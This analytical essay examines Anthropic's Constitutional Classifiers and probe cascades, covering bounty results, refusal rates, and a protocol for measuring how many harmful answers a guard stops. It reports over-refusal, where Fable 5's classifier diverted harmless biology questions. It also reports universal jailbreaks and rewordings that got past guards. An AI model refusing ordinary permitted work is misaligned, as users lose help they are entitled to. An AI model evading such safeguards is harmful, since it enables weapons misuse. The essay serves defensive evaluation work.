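A guard that reads only the request has to predict what the assistant will write. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check the answer as well. For the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but block help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers used a language model without safety training to generate requests and answers based on the rules, then varied these by translation, paraphrase and other means. They trained one classifier to read requests and another to read answers. The answer classifier updates its score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

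This version cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. An earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of paid attacks, but Sharma and colleagues accepted a much higher refusal rate to make it that strong.

Checking requests and answers separately leaves a gap, because an answer can look harmless until one reads the request beside it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) closed this gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the request while the assistant is still writing. They used the kind of classifier they had been using for requests, with no special training, and gave it the whole exchange.

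Anthropic paid people to attack this system and three others, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Each attacker had to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

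| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

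Attackers found less than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query in the exchange classifier as in the separate classifiers, but the numbers are small. If the two systems were equally weak, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Pooling the three newer systems, which all read the whole exchange, gives stronger evidence. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, a result that chance would produce only about one time in twenty. But this calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats every query as a separate attempt, whereas an attacker may refine one idea over thousands of queries.

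The systems also protected different assistants, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate classifiers and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference matters little, because in earlier tests the strength of the whole system depended mainly on the classifiers. They may be right, but an attack also has to get past the assistant, and these results can't show how much of the improvement came from Opus 4.

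Anthropic designed the classifiers, ran the bounty program and set the questions. Outsiders who tested related versions got less reassuring results. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government testers found a range of vulnerabilities in its classifiers before and after release. Experts outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks (methods that work on most questions in a field) for the cascade of two exchange classifiers. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. The bounty program found no universal jailbreak for the newest system in the table, but that is weak evidence that none exists.

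### The cascade and its refusal rate

Reading every exchange with a capable classifier is expensive, so Anthropic's newest system in the table uses a cascade. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the assistant's activations, scores each exchange as the assistant writes. If the score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, the exchange goes to an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

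final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

It refuses if the result is above a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on similar probes for Google's models, traces cascades back to a 2001 object detector whose first stage used little compute and rejected most negative examples.

The second stage clears most of the exchanges that the probe flags, so the developer can set the probe's threshold low without annoying many users. However, the external classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe flags, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch harmful answers that the probe missed. If the probe misses 5% of harmful answers at its low threshold, the whole system misses at least 5%, however good the external classifier is.

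In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic calls an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the first Constitutional Classifiers. But when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of live traffic. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from something other than the exchange classifier or the cascade, perhaps from better training or a different threshold. The 0.05% and 0.38% figures also measure slightly different things, since the first is the share of queries that the classifiers flagged and the second is the increase, in percentage points, in Claude's total refusals. Neither figure is the false-refusal rate of the whole stack, which would include the harmless requests that Claude itself refuses.

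### False refusals in a wider field

Few people ask Claude about nerve agents or nuclear weapons, so a classifier could block every question on these subjects, including the harmless ones, and still refuse only a tiny share of all traffic. The 0.05% refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how many harmless requests a classifier for fraud or harassment would refuse, because harmful requests on those subjects resemble many ordinary ones.

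When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifier covered such a wide field that it diverted almost all biology queries, including harmless ones, to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, made new training data from it and retrained the classifier. Biology-related switches fell by about 85%. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model, so professional biologists gained little.

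This remedy resembles Karne's harmless rewordings in supplying harmless examples close to the boundary. OR-Bench prompts are also close to the boundary, yet they made Karne's guard worse. The difference may be that Anthropic generates its harmful and harmless examples by the same process, so writing style doesn't reveal the label. This is conjecture, because Anthropic hasn't published a test with mismatched styles.

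The classifiers that guard Fable 5 against misuse in hacking also have two stages, a probe and then a classifier, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. The classifiers are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, according to the new model's system card.

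### Whether a probe adds a different signal

Cunningham and colleagues say that the probe and the external classifier pick up complementary signals. They tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems, excluding anyone whose attempts were in the training data. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat messages and counted how many harmful answers got through. Flagging a request that the assistant refuses anyway does not improve a classifier's score on this measure.

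By itself, the probe did almost as well as the external classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging their scores let fewer harmful answers through than using either alone. Averaging two external classifiers of different sizes helped much less. The probe and the external classifier also ordered the exchanges less similarly than the two external classifiers did, as measured by rank correlation.

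The averaging result is better evidence than the rank correlation. A rank correlation covers all the exchanges, including those that both classifiers flag with confidence, and the order of those makes no difference to safety. Safety depends on whether the two classifiers miss the same harmful answers at the threshold in use, which φ would measure. The averaging result has a smaller flaw, because the researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test exchanges themselves. However, equal weights did nearly as well.

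These results seem to conflict with Karne's, in which two activation probes caught less than a quarter of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. The studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Karne | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Gemma-4-31B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Probe's training data | 3,000 general prompts, harmful and harmless | Synthetic exchanges about weapons of mass destruction and harmless subjects |
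| Text the probe covers | Request | Request and answer |
| Activations it uses | One layer of the network | All layers |
| Harmful subjects in the test | Eight broad categories | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Test prompts | Public requests, mostly reworded by a language model | Attacks by people seeking a reward |
| WildChat messages flagged | 1% | 0.1% |

The results can also both be true, because Karne asked whether probes do badly on the requests the assistant answers, while Cunningham and colleagues asked whether a probe and a text classifier make different errors. At a 1% false-positive rate, Qwen3Guard alone let through 245 of the 344 requests that softer wording got past Gemma, and Karne's linear probe alone let through 270. When Karne averaged their rankings, the pair let through 225 at the same false-positive rate. This is a weak version of the effect that Anthropic found, and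 it still leaves about two-thirds of the requests uncaught.

However, the gain in Karne's results may not come from mixing text and activations. Averaging the two activation probes gave a slightly larger gain, reducing the number let through from 259 for the better probe alone to 232.

We can only guess why Anthropic's probe did so much better, since nobody has changed these conditions one at a time. The most plausible reason is that it also covers the assistant's answer. An indirect request may leave Gemma's harm reading low, but the activations could change once the assistant starts writing harmful instructions. The training data may also have helped, because the paraphrased exchanges would have trained the probe to recognize the same subject in many wordings, much as Karne's rewordings did for Qwen3Guard. The narrow field probably made the task easier too. A probe can identify many harmful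 exchanges by detecting that the conversation is about producing a toxin, whereas no single topic marks a request as fraud.

Using all the layers also seems to have mattered, since Cunningham and colleagues' probe let more harmful answers through when they gave it fewer layers. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that adding an instruction to classify the input, and then reading the activations, consistently improved the detection of malicious requests on benchmarks the probe had not trained on. Naming the real criterion in that instruction helped further at low false-positive rates. Neither Karne nor Cunningham and colleagues describe using such an instruction, so Karne's probes might have done better with one, which is another reason not to generalize from one kind of probe.

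A researcher could settle much of this by training Karne's probes on whole exchanges and running them on Gemma's answers to the 340 indirect requests. If recall rose sharply, that would mean the probes had lacked information contained in the answers. If it stayed near 22%, the probes would be missing these requests because of how Gemma represents the subject, and reading more of the conversation wouldn't help.

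### Measuring what a guard adds

A developer doesn't have to settle these questions to choose a guard, because it is possible to measure directly how many harmful answers a guard would stop. Karne's method can be extended to a whole stack as follows:

1. Collect harmful requests on the subjects that matter to the service, in several wordings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) recommends prompts that don't come from public benchmarks, since a guard may have trained on those.
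2. Send each request to the assistant several times, with the same settings and system prompt as in the real service. Grade the responses against the original, plainly worded request, have people check a sample, and keep the requests that got at least one harmful answer.
3. Collect harmless requests from the service's own traffic and record which ones the assistant refuses. Choose the largest share of harmless requests that the whole stack may refuse, such as 1% more than the assistant refuses alone.
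4. Set the thresholds of each candidate stack to use exactly that allowance, then check the resulting rate on harmless requests that played no part in setting them.
5. Run each stack on the requests from step 2 and count how many harmful answers it stops. An output check should read the answers that the assistant actually gave.

The shared allowance in step 3 keeps the comparison fair, since a pair of guards usually raises more false alarms than either guard alone.

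The number of answered requests determines how precise the result is. If a guard catches a share *r* of *n* answered requests, the 95% confidence interval extends about

1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

on either side of *r*. For a guard that catches half of them, this is 10 percentage points with 100 answered requests, 5 points with 400 and 2.5 points with 1,600. Karne's test on 105 requests put the original guard's recall between 16% and 33% and the retrained guard's between 83% and 94%. That is ample to show an improvement from 24% to 89%, but too imprecise to choose between guards that catch 85% and 90%.

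About 400 answered requests is a reasonable target for most developers. The number of requests they would have to start with depends on how often the assistant answers. At Gemma's rates, with eight responses to each request, the requirements would be:

| Wording | Requests that Gemma answered | Requests needed for 400 answered | Responses to grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 53% | about 760 | 6,100 |
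| Direct | 11% | about 3,600 | 29,000 |
| As in the original benchmarks | 9% | about 4,300 | 35,000 |
| Blunt | 2% | about 22,000 | 170,000 |

A language model can grade a few thousand responses at little expense, so it is practical to start with indirect requests. Stopping after the assistant's first harmful answer would save much of the work. Several wordings of one request should count as a single item when calculating the interval, because a guard that misses one wording will often miss the others.

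Testing two stacks on the same requests measures the difference in their recall more precisely than testing each on a separate set of the same size. If the stacks give different verdicts on 30% of 400 answered requests, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. With a separate set of 400 for each stack, it would be about 7 points if each stack catches around half.

The set of harmless requests has to be larger. Measuring a 1% false-refusal rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 requests, close to the 10,000 that Karne used. Measuring a rate as low as Anthropic's 0.05% to within 0.02 points would take about 48,000. Large services can easily collect that many, but a small company might have to accept a rougher estimate.

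The main objection to this protocol is that its harmful requests are a test set, which may not match real use. A developer who fills it with indirect requests, because the assistant answers so many of them, will learn how well the guard handles indirect requests, not how much harm it prevents in service. Reporting recall separately for each kind of wording avoids confusing the two. Where logs and privacy rules allow, the developer can then weight the results by the share of real harmful answers that each kind of request produces.

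The developer also has to repeat step 2 with every update to the assistant, even if the guard hasn't changed, because a new version will answer different requests. Fixed requests can't show how the complete system performs against people who adapt to it. To test this, the developer has to pay skilled attackers to try to break the system, as Anthropic did, and count only the attacks that get a harmful answer past every layer.
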